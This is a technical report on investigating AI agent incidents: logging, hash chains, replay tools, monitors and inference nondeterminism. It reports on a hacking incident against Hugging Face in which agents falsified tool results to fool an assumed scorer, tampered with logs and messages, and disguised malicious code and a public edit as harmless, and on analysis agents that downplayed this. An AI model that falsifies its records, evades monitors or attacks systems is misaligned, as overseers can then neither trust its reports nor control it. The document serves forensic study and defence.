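To order events from different agents when their clocks may disagree, the record needs causal links, in which each event stores the identifiers of the earlier events it depends on. If agent A posts a message with an identifier, and the record of agent B reading it includes the same identifier, then A's post came before B's reading, whatever their clocks showed. Everything A did before the post therefore came before everything B did after reading it. If B then wrote to C, everything A did before the post also came before everything C did after reading B's message. Two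 events with no chain of links between them stay unordered, but an investigator loses little because neither event could have influenced the other through a recorded channel.

METR had to build such links afterwards. It had a model go through each transcript in stretches and pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. It then matched writers to readers using identifying strings in the text. The result covered about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board contained, mainly because it included duplicates and messages that agents had tried and failed to post. This kind of tracing was rough, but it made new findings possible. For example, in nine of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator.

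A server's own log of who read what could supply such links more reliably, but only if it distinguishes between readers. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential. The names on the board also do little to identify agents, because the agents chose them. Some agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys, but not until July 13. The signatures let a reader check that the same key holder had written those messages. METR counted 19 agents with keys and a little over 400 signed messages, a tiny share of the traffic.

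Even a perfect causal link proves only that B had read A's message before it acted. B might have done the same thing anyway.

### False tool calls

In at least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7% of the set, agents deliberately falsified tool calls, so the result shown did not come from the command shown. According to METR, the agents' reasoning shows they did this because they assumed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and an earlier estimate with looser criteria was about 50%.

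All the falsified calls that METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word and then paused returned a different word immediately. In another, a command should have created a file, but no file appeared. The agents' reasoning text also helped, since some agents wrote there that a test had worked, and METR found no sign of agents falsifying their reasoning to fool the scorer. An investigator can check other records the same way, by comparing a tool result with the time the call took, the later state of the files, and what the model wrote next.

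A more careful falsification could pass all of these checks. METR argues that this is unlikely because completely hidden tampering is far more sophisticated than the crude tests it saw, and an agent that progressed from one to the other should have left some intermediate cases. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if METR's search would have found those cases. The search missed several known examples, including one by the agent that founded the board.

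OpenAI's own technical report on the incident appears to contradict this finding, even though the 96 transcripts came from OpenAI. The report describes models that tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but it states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate "tool trajectories" affected the logs that its graders or monitors "ultimately see".

Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the harness had written it. METR also found no agent that had succeeded in doing this, at least up to July 13. Agents did edit and delete log files inside their own containers, but Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, notes in his summary of the findings that the transcripts did not come from those files. A tool call can be falsified without any change to the stored log, because the harness stores the false result exactly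 as it receives it.

The statements would also be compatible if the graders and monitors worked from other data. METR understood that OpenAI's scoring of the exercise did not involve a model reading the transcript, so a false tool result there could not have affected the score. This explanation fits the monitors less well. OpenAI describes its expanded monitoring as examining reasoning and tool actions, and a monitor that read these transcripts would have read the false results too. If OpenAI means that its monitors could see only genuine results, the claim conflicts with METR's finding unless the monitors receive a separate feed that neither report describes. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that nobody altered the stored logs.

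### Hash chains

A hash chain is a standard way to detect alterations to a stored log. The harness calculates a hash for each event from the event's text and the hash of the event before it:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th event, *h*<sub>i</sub> is its hash and *H* is a cryptographic hash function. *H* always gives the same output for the same input, but changing even one character of the input changes the output unpredictably. It is practically impossible to find a second input with the same output. Each hash therefore depends on its own event and every earlier one.

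Suppose that, in E4 to E6 of the refund case, someone later edits E5 to make the second refund look justified. The short hashes in this table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Event | Stored hash | Text when somebody checks the log | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | 7c1e | The model requests a refund of $80 | 7c1e |
| E5 | b309 | "Refund declined" (originally "timeout after 30 seconds") | 41fa |
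| E6 | e85d | The model requests the refund again | 0d92 |

The checker recalculates the chain from the beginning. E4 matches, but E5 doesn't because its text has changed, and E6 doesn't because its hash depends on E5's. The first mismatch shows where the log changed. Deleting E5, inserting an extra event or swapping two events would also break the chain.

Because the function *H* is public, someone who can rewrite the whole log can edit E5 and recalculate every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. To make such a change detectable, the harness has to send the hashes, or at least the latest one, somewhere the editor cannot reach. A checker who holds an outside copy of *h*<sub>8</sub> would see that the altered log ends in a different value.

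The outside copy is also the only way to detect that events have been deleted from the end of the log. If someone deletes E6, E7 and E8, the remaining chain from E1 to E5 still verifies, and the log shows an agent that requested one refund, received a timeout and stopped. An outside copy of *h*<sub>8</sub> and the number of events would reveal that three events are missing. This protection depends on how often the harness sends the hash out. If it does so once a minute, someone who gains control of the machine can still remove up to a minute of history undetected.

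A hash chain cannot detect an event that was false when the harness captured it, so a chain calculated over the 96 transcripts would have verified all of them despite the false results. E5 is a milder case of the same limit. Its entry is accurate, but no calculation on the log can show the payment behind it.

It also matters whether the agents could alter the outside record. In the Hugging Face case, METR checked the transcripts against the message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20, a week after the attack ended. By July 19 the agents had administrator permissions on the system that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages and found no successful attempts, but it had no transcripts from July 19. It considers large-scale alteration unlikely but does not rule it out.

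### Records that other people keep

To catch an entry that was false or incomplete from the start, an investigator needs a record from a system the agent did not control, such as the payment service's books in the refund case. In the Hugging Face case, outside records established that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems and saw no connection to the intrusion. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

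The matching credentials were strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident, since two companies are very unlikely to find the same secret strings by chance. They weren't conclusive, because the agents had begun their attack with credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and other people could have found those too. OpenAI's report says only that the match made a connection "possible". The server address and the storage account made the connection much firmer, because Hugging Face had found both independently.

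Hugging Face's own timeline of the attack, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company recovered these actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used as a base, and checked them against its own server logs. False or missing entries in the agents' logs would show up as mismatches unless the agents had also altered the server logs to match. The count is a minimum because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

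Agreement between two accounts is weaker evidence if both rest on the same data. METR dates the first commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers to the afternoon of July 11, and OpenAI's report gives 16:07 UTC that day. But METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so a fault in OpenAI's logging could have affected both accounts. METR also reports that the transcripts show the agents losing access on July 13. That date is better supported, because Hugging Face separately reports that it cut them off that day.

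Outside records can also show an investigator where to look. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes 122 runs in which agents attempted a hacking exercise with open internet access. On the morning of July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff opened the transcripts within minutes and found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

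The earliest of those actions dated from July 25. Nobody noticed anything for three days, until an entry in a network log, which no harness had written, drew attention to the runs. Ezell and colleagues' list of what to store concentrates on the agent and its components, so a deployer who stored everything on it might still have no such log.

AISI's case also shows that an outside record is not always more reliable than the run's own record. When people publicly questioned the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity on the site to make it look harmless. The public page would then have misled anyone who saw nothing else. The run's own record, if complete, would contain both the original text and the edit.

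### AI agents as analysts

The Hugging Face evidence was too long for anyone to read in six days, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens each. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed trees of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

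Its main method was the sweep, in which the model went through every transcript in stretches for each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The human investigators checked selected passages.

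The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly that METR merged the two categories.

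Positive findings from such an analysis are easier to check than negative ones. If an agent reports that a certain entry contains a falsified tool call, a person can open the entry and look, but confirming a report that there are no other cases would require repeating the whole search. In the test of the 285 transcripts, the more thorough second search found six matches where the first had found three. METR's "at least 96" is therefore a sound lower limit, but its statements that it did not see something are much weaker evidence.

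METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the account might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR found no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but both still made the behaviour look better than it was.

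GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to it. METR could not rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigators, and worried that reading hundreds of transcripts of agents helping one another might make the model more likely to do so.

Investigators can at least avoid using a model that was involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which AI agents analysed the full log of more than 17,000 attacker events. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the company decoded most of the attack's encrypted material with openly available models, chiefly GLM-5.2, which comes from a different developer. Using another developer's model removes the conflict of interest, but the model can still make ordinary errors. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough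 time would not have made most of its agents' mistakes, but also that people alone could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time available.

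## Replaying a run from its recorded responses

Once investigators trust a record, they can use it to run the harness again. Playback doesn't need the model, so it still works after a developer has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It also moves no money and sends no messages, provided that the playback program intercepts every call, which some published systems don't do.

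### The algorithm

During the original run, a recorder stores each request the harness sends to a model or tool, along with the response. During playback, the harness starts again from the first recorded instruction, and a playback program handles each request in five steps.

1. Normalise the request. The program puts it into a standard form, for instance by sorting its fields and removing identifiers that are different every time.
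2. Hash the normalised request.
3. Look up the recorded response stored under that hash.
4. Return the response to the harness without contacting the model or the tool.
5. Compare the next event that the harness produces with the recorded one, and report any difference.

In *The Log is the Agent*, the hash for a model call covers the system message, the user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. The key for a tool call is the tool's name and a hash of its arguments.

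The refund run needs seven lookups, four for model calls and three for tool calls.

| Event | What the harness does | What the playback program supplies |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Starts the run | The recorded customer message |
| E2 | Sends the first assembled input | The recorded request to read the order |
| E3 | Asks for order 4417 | The recorded order, paid and not refunded |
| E4 | Sends an input that includes the order | The recorded request for a refund |
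| E5 | Asks for a refund of $80 | The recorded timeout message |
| E6 | Sends an input that includes the timeout | The recorded second request for a refund |
| E7 | Asks for a refund of $80 | The recorded success |
| E8 | Sends an input that includes the success | The recorded message to the customer |

The refund requests answered at E5 and E7 name the same tool, order and amount, so they have the same hash, but their recorded responses differ. A program that keeps one response per hash will therefore return the wrong one at E5 or E7. If it returns the success at E5, the next assembled input will contain a success where the original had a timeout, and its hash will match nothing in the record. If the program calls the live model in such cases, the model will probably tell the customer that the refund went through, and the playback will end after a single payment without reproducing the incident.

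In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use a count instead of a hash. Their system gives the *k*th call to a tool the *k*th recorded response, so the first refund request gets the timeout and the second gets the success. But if a changed harness sends refunds for two different orders in the opposite sequence, each receives the other's result, and Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses such reorderings. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, requires the program to validate both the event's position and the normalised content of the request before it returns a recorded result.

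The method is older than language models. In event sourcing, an established pattern in data systems, a program stores every change in order and calculates its current state from the list, much as a bank can calculate a balance from the entries in an account. Record-and-replay debuggers such as rr capture the whole execution of an ordinary program and reproduce it, so that a developer can examine a rare fault repeatedly. Web developers store replies from web services in files called cassettes and test their programs against those replies. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites both rr and cassettes, but its "deterministic replay" repeats the recorded tool calls live, without the model, so replaying the refund run this way would pay the customer again.

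### Strict and permissive replay

*The Log is the Agent* describes ActiveGraph, a system in which pieces of code react to events in a log by calling models or tools and adding new events. ActiveGraph has two replay modes, which differ mainly in whether they carry out step 5.

ActiveGraph loads a run in permissive mode by default. It takes the events straight from the log and uses the recorded response for any request whose hash matches. If a hash doesn't match, for example because somebody has edited a prompt, it calls the live model and adds the result to the new run. In strict mode, it reruns the code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference with an error that names the event.

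Code that reads the clock passes replay in permissive mode but fails in strict mode. Suppose the refund harness writes an internal note, "refund requested at 14:02:00", and an investigator replays the run at 09:15 the next morning. In permissive mode, the note comes from the log with its old time. In strict mode, the harness writes the note again with 09:15 in it, and the comparison fails at that event.

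The problem is more serious if the harness puts the time into the assembled input. The hash of the request then changes, so under the permissive rule a live model answers the request, and the playback becomes an unintended rerun from that point. ActiveGraph's log has a field that shows whether a model's reply came from the record. An investigator should check this field for every model call before relying on a permissive replay.

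ActiveGraph's rules are meant to prevent this. They forbid code from reading the clock or generating random values directly, and they let it reach files and networks only through the system's own recorded calls. Code that needs the time uses the timestamp of the event that triggered it. But ActiveGraph doesn't enforce these rules while the code runs, so code that breaks them works normally and fails only in a later strict replay. A developer can then fix the code and run it again, but this won't recover the missing value for someone investigating a past incident, because nobody stored it. A deployer could find such faults earlier by replaying a sample of ordinary runs in strict mode.

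The paper's evidence is a single demonstration. A sample program that researches three companies for an investor produced 671 events, including the results of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs produced byte-identical logs. Every response came from files supplied with the software. The paper gives no baseline and no figure for recording overhead. It also calls a clean strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", but this is true only of the harness, because the model takes no part in the replay.

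### New code against an old run

A replay that uses recorded responses for every call cannot test a repair to a tool, because the tool's code never runs. *Chronicle* addresses this with cut-point replay, in which some calls run live with new code while the rest receive their recorded responses. Despite the name, the developer can choose any set of calls to run live, not only those after a certain point.

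In the refund case, a developer could add a check that refuses a second refund on an order until somebody confirms what happened to the first. The playback would supply everything up to the second request and then run the new check on it. If the check refused the request, the recorded reply at E8, in which the agent tells the customer that $80 was refunded, would no longer fit. Seeing what the agent would say instead requires a live model call, so that part of the test is a rerun.

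Chawla and Koul tested the method on six small incidents they had built. In one, an agent took the size of a refund from the order's identifier, which on order 4417 might mean a refund of $4,417. In another, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. For each incident, the cut-point test failed the faulty tool, passed the repaired one, and passed a harmless rewording. The baseline, which supplied every recorded response, failed all three versions each time because it returned the recorded unsafe result.

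They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another, to see how many the tests would detect. Cut-point tests detected 51, and the baseline detected none. Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. The other 31 still blocked the unsafe action but altered details that the test deliberately ignored, such as a status label. A single recorded incident tests a repair against only one input, so a check that stops the second refund on order 4417 might still fail on an order paid in another currency.

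Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per call, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. With a real model on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within normal variation. These timings are for recording in memory. A record meant as evidence must also be saved to storage that the agent cannot alter, which would take longer. The store grew by at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, but each of these agents made only three calls, and the stored inputs of a long run would be far larger.

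Full playback reproduced every run identically over 20 repetitions. Simple stand-in programs replaced the models, so this result covers only the lookup and the code around it. The incidents contained no retries. *Chronicle* also cannot yet reproduce an error that a tool raised as an exception, which is how many programs signal a timeout. If the refund tool signaled timeouts that way, *Chronicle* could not play back E5.

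### Saved versions of the workspace

When a replay switches from recorded responses to live execution, the agent's files have to be in the state they were in at that point in the original run. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentRewind to let agents recover from their own mistakes. It ties every call to a saved version of the files.

AgentRewind writes one record for each model call and each tool call. Each record contains a hash of the normalised input, the full input and output, and identifiers for two snapshots of the workspace (the folder in which the agent works), taken before and after the call. AgentRewind makes the snapshots with git, a standard tool for tracking versions of files, and keeps them outside the workspace so they do not mix with the agent's own use of git. To return to an earlier point, it starts a fresh process, takes the earlier model and tool results from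 the log, restores the files from the chosen snapshot, and lets the model continue live.

The pairs of snapshots are useful to an investigator even if nobody restores anything. Comparing the snapshots from before and after a command shows which files changed in between, regardless of what the command printed. This would help expose some falsified tool calls like those in the Hugging Face transcripts. But AgentRewind takes each snapshot when the next call begins, so if an agent leaves a program running in the background, that program's later changes will appear under whichever call is in progress at the time.

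Zhuang and colleagues measured whether going back helps agents finish their work. They ran 82 long engineering tasks three times under each of four strategies.

| Strategy | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
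| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The smaller model's gain over starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper gives no figures for the time or storage the snapshots require.

With GPT-5.4, a variant that restored the conversation but not the files solved 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. An investigator who restores a transcript to an earlier point and continues it with today's files creates the same mismatch, so the agent's behaviour from then on may be weak evidence about the incident.

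The snapshots leave out git's history folders and files that hold secrets. AgentRewind backs up the history folders separately, but only when they are in a subfolder. If an agent rewrote the git history of a project at the top level of its workspace, restoring a snapshot would not undo it. Restoring files also cannot undo effects outside them, such as a payment.

### Calls that still run live

Chronicle records only the calls that a developer has marked. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a program that records network traffic instead. It sits between the agent and everything outside it, stores each exchange, and later supplies the stored replies with no outside connection. Developers do not have to change the agent's code, so no network call is missed because a developer forgot to mark it.

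When agrepl compares two runs, it separates meaningful differences in web traffic headers from noise, such as details added by the servers that relay a page. Over 250 replays of five workloads, Mudasiru reports a fidelity score of 1.0 and a 98.3% reduction in median time per step. The speedup is unsurprising, since no model has to generate anything. The fidelity score is more encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with Chronicle's 20 identical repetitions, which used different agents and recorded at a different layer.

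Taiwrash's project page, *agrepl*, describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". This is true of the network replies, but agrepl also reruns the command that originally started the agent. If the agent then deletes a local folder, the deletion would presumably happen again, because it involves no network request. An investigator should therefore replay the run on a disposable copy of the machine.

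*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports a similar gap in a system designed for audits. Its default mode, mocked replay, supplied every model response from the record and made no live model calls in ten test scenarios. It could not supply tool responses, however, so tool calls went to the live environment, with restrictions on tools that make changes. Only two of the ten workloads finished. In the refund case, such a replay would contact the payment service at E5 and, unless the restrictions stopped it, pay the customer a third time. By October, according to a later description also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), mocked replay supplied results for tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking tools to models. The September version also has a "forensic" mode, which executes nothing and is safer to start with.

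### How playback fails

Most replay failures appear as a request with no matching response, so the playback program needs a rule for that case. Strict replay stops, and permissive replay calls the live model. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of how well agents use tools, returns an error to the agent. It also accepts arguments that only approximately match a recorded call. These rules suit a benchmark because it has to score agents that take different routes through the same task. An investigator should choose a program that stops, because the error would be an event that never happened in the original run, and approximate matching could return the result of an $80 refund to a request for $800.

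Parallel calls are a common source of mismatches. Suppose the refund harness had requested the order and the customer's history together, and the history arrived first and went first into the next assembled input. In playback both results arrive almost immediately, perhaps in the opposite sequence, which would change the input's hash even though the content is the same. To prevent this, the recorder can store the sequence of arrival for the playback program to impose. *Repair or Resample?* includes such scheduling decisions among the things a recorder must capture. Chronicle does not yet capture parallel tool calls.

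If a harness upgrade adds one sentence to the system prompt, the hash of every model request changes and every lookup fails from the first call onward. The solution is to keep the old harness, including its software libraries and the code that normalises requests, since changing that code also changes the hashes. Recordings made for testing are a poor substitute for an incident record. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* advises developers to delete a recording and make a new one when an agent's instructions change significantly, which keeps a test current but would destroy the evidence of an incident.

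Unrecorded reads can change the harness's behaviour without changing any request. For example, the refund limit may be in a settings file that the recorder didn't save. If the deployer has since lowered the limit to $50, the harness will read the new figure in playback and stop at E4 to ask for an approval that the original run didn't need. The comparison in step 5 would reveal the difference, as long as the original record included the permission decision. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' actions, divides what a run depends on into calculations that anyone can repeat, things that somebody can save a copy of, and changeable things that nobody captured. Replay cannot cover the third group. A settings file is in the second group if the recorder saved it and in the third if it didn't.

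Redaction can also break the hashes. Suppose the customer's message contains an email address, and the recorder hashes the first model request before replacing the address with "[removed]" in everything it stores. In playback, the harness builds the request from the redacted message, so its hash doesn't match. The recorder should redact before hashing, and the playback program should apply the same redaction rules. But then two requests that differ only in a redacted field, such as refunds to two different cards, have the same hash. Using a consistent placeholder for each value, such as "card A" and "card B", keeps them distinct.

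Gaps in the record matter more for playback than for reading. METR could still learn a great deal from Hugging Face transcripts that lacked a few percent of the agents' activity. A playback of one of those runs might stop at the first gap, because the harness would make a request with no stored response.

### What a playback establishes

Playback shows how the harness handled the recorded responses, so it can supply assembled model inputs that the record lacks. An investigator can then see, for example, whether the harness shortened the timeout message before passing it to the model. If the record does contain the inputs, the investigator can carry out the completeness test described earlier by comparing them with those produced by playback. The investigator can also add logging to the harness and play the run back again to observe internal steps missing from the original record.

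Playback can also distinguish harness faults from model choices. If the refund harness had repeated the timed-out call on its own, the playback would show two refund requests after a single model reply. In E1 to E8, each refund request follows its own reply, so both requests came from the model.

Replaying a run from its recorded responses does not show that the model would respond that way again. If the model requested a second refund in the recorded run, that request will appear in all 1,000 of an investigator's replays, whether the model's original chance of making it was 99% or 1%. Estimating that chance requires reruns that call the model again.

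Playback also does not test whether the recorded responses were true. The falsified tool results in the Hugging Face transcripts would play back without error. *Proof of Execution* describes the fidelity of a replay as "*internal* consistency under the recorded context" and does not claim that the outside world is unchanged.

### Running a new monitor over old transcripts

A transcript can also be fed to a program that did not exist when the incident happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran transcripts through its auto-review system, in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before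 the agents breached Hugging Face.

These tests provide evidence about detection, because the monitor reads what real agents wrote and did in a real attack. They can't show what the agents would have done after a block. If auto-review had blocked the tenth action in a transcript, the agent would have received a refusal and might then have given up or found a route that the monitor did not recognise. Any later actions that the monitor flags in the transcript might therefore never have happened.

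How people would have responded to a warning is also uncertain. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking exercise and found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the exercise was not required. OpenAI has since changed its procedure and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Whether a day's warning would have prevented the breach depends as much on the response procedure as on the monitor.

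A monitor can also look better on a past incident than it will on the next one. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour in its reviews of old runs, but it gives no false-alarm rate with its detection claims. Those reviews covered millions of transcripts, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one ordinary transcript in 1,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms for every million. A fairer test would include ordinary transcripts and incidents that played no part in the monitor's design.

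OpenAI had to run agents again to find out how they would behave with different safeguards. It built a new evaluation after the incident and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt.

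## Why asking the model again gives a different answer

Unlike playback, a rerun calls the model again, and the new reply often differs from the recorded one even when every visible setting is the same. Rerunning the input that preceded E6 might produce the second refund request, a message asking the customer to wait, or another call to read the order.

### Random sampling

The most familiar cause is deliberate. A model generates text one token at a time. At each position it calculates a score for every token it knows, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

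*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*y*<sub>i</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*y*<sub>j</sub>/*T*</sup>

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible at some point before E6, "refund" with a score of 2 and "check" with a score of 1. The server draws "refund" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. At zero the formula no longer works, and the server takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the reply should then be the same every time.

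### Additions that depend on order

In practice, replies vary at temperature zero too, and the reason starts with how computers add. They store a model's scores as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of significant digits. If a computer kept three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250, because the exact sum of 1,253.4 does not fit. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions:

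(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a number that large. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test that adds up eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

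A model computes its scores through a very large number of such additions, so changing their order can shift a score slightly. This usually doesn't change which token scores highest, because one token is well ahead of the rest, but it can when the top two are nearly tied.

### Batches that change with server load

The calculation that produces a model's scores normally contains no step whose order depends on timing. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most models, and the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the order of additions changes between identical requests because a GPU does many at once and combines them in whatever order they finish.

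According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is other people's requests. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The numerical routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request may have its numbers added in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. No text passes from one user to another, and users can neither see nor control the batch size.

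The way a server splits a long input has a similar effect. A routine that works in blocks of 32 items needs four blocks for 128 items received together. If 80 of them are already in memory and 48 are new, a common type of routine uses three blocks for the old items and two for the new ones, which changes the order of the additions.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The responses diverged further after that, and the most common complete text occurred only 78 times. If a record had contained one of these texts, a rerun would have reproduced it at most about 8% of the time.

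The company fixed this by writing routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. For a sum over 1,000 items, a standard routine might split the items into four pieces of 250 to keep four processor cores busy, and into a different number of pieces at other times. The new routine always makes pieces of 256 and puts the remaining 232 items in a last piece. With these routines, all 1,000 completions were identical.

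Deterministic software is slower. One GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies from a smaller model with the standard software and 42 seconds, about 60% longer, with the improved deterministic version. Thinking Machines Lab had not yet optimised its routines much, so the gap may narrow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the lab's work, for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such routines slow down all of a server's traffic, even when only a little of it needs to be repeatable.

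That objection is hard to overcome in an investigation, because nobody knows in advance which call will matter. Turning on the deterministic routines afterwards makes the reruns match one another, but it doesn't make them match an original reply that the server generated at an unknown batch size.

### Other machines, other versions

Thinking Machines Lab's identical results also depend on keeping the hardware and software the same. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, list the type of GPU, the version of its software and the choice of numerical routines as further sources of variation. Another source is specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. They note that the other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token uses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*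 reports that responses differed significantly when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changed. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

The answer can also differ because the provider has changed the model or the service around it. If the provider announces a new version, an investigator can at least look for the old one. But *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates and replaced numerical routines among the reasons that the output of commercial services varies. To limit the effect of such changes, its experiments ran the methods under comparison on the same day. An investigator who starts weeks after an incident can't rerun the model on the day it happened.

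Rerunning a model after a fault has been repaired can mislead an investigator as much as running a new version. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Users who wrote in English sometimes received Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the generated code had obvious syntax errors. If an agent had caused harm during those weeks, a rerun after the repair would not have reproduced the fault, and the investigator might have blamed the harness or bad luck.

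The same model can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of vendors that served Kimi K2, a model with public weights. On coarse statistics about how the model called tools, some vendors' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version.

Sometimes the input has changed. Some providers insert the current date into the system prompt without showing it to the user. *Dating the Model* (2026), a study of these hidden dates, found that the model returned identical outputs across several runs once the date was fixed. An investigator who resends a July request in October may therefore unknowingly send a slightly different input.

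### How often hosted models repeat themselves

The most detailed measurements come from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), published in final form in 2025 as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. The study ran multiple-choice questions from eight tasks ten times on each of five hosted models, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed, for an easy task (deciding whether a described path ends where it began) and a hard one (college mathematics).

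| Model | Path: same answer | Path: same text | Maths: same answer | Maths: same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% | 46.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 86.0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 64.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.8% | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Accuracy on a task varied by up to 15% from one run to another. The worst case was Mixtral on mathematics, where 75% of the questions got a correct answer in at least one of the ten runs, but only 3% got one in all ten.

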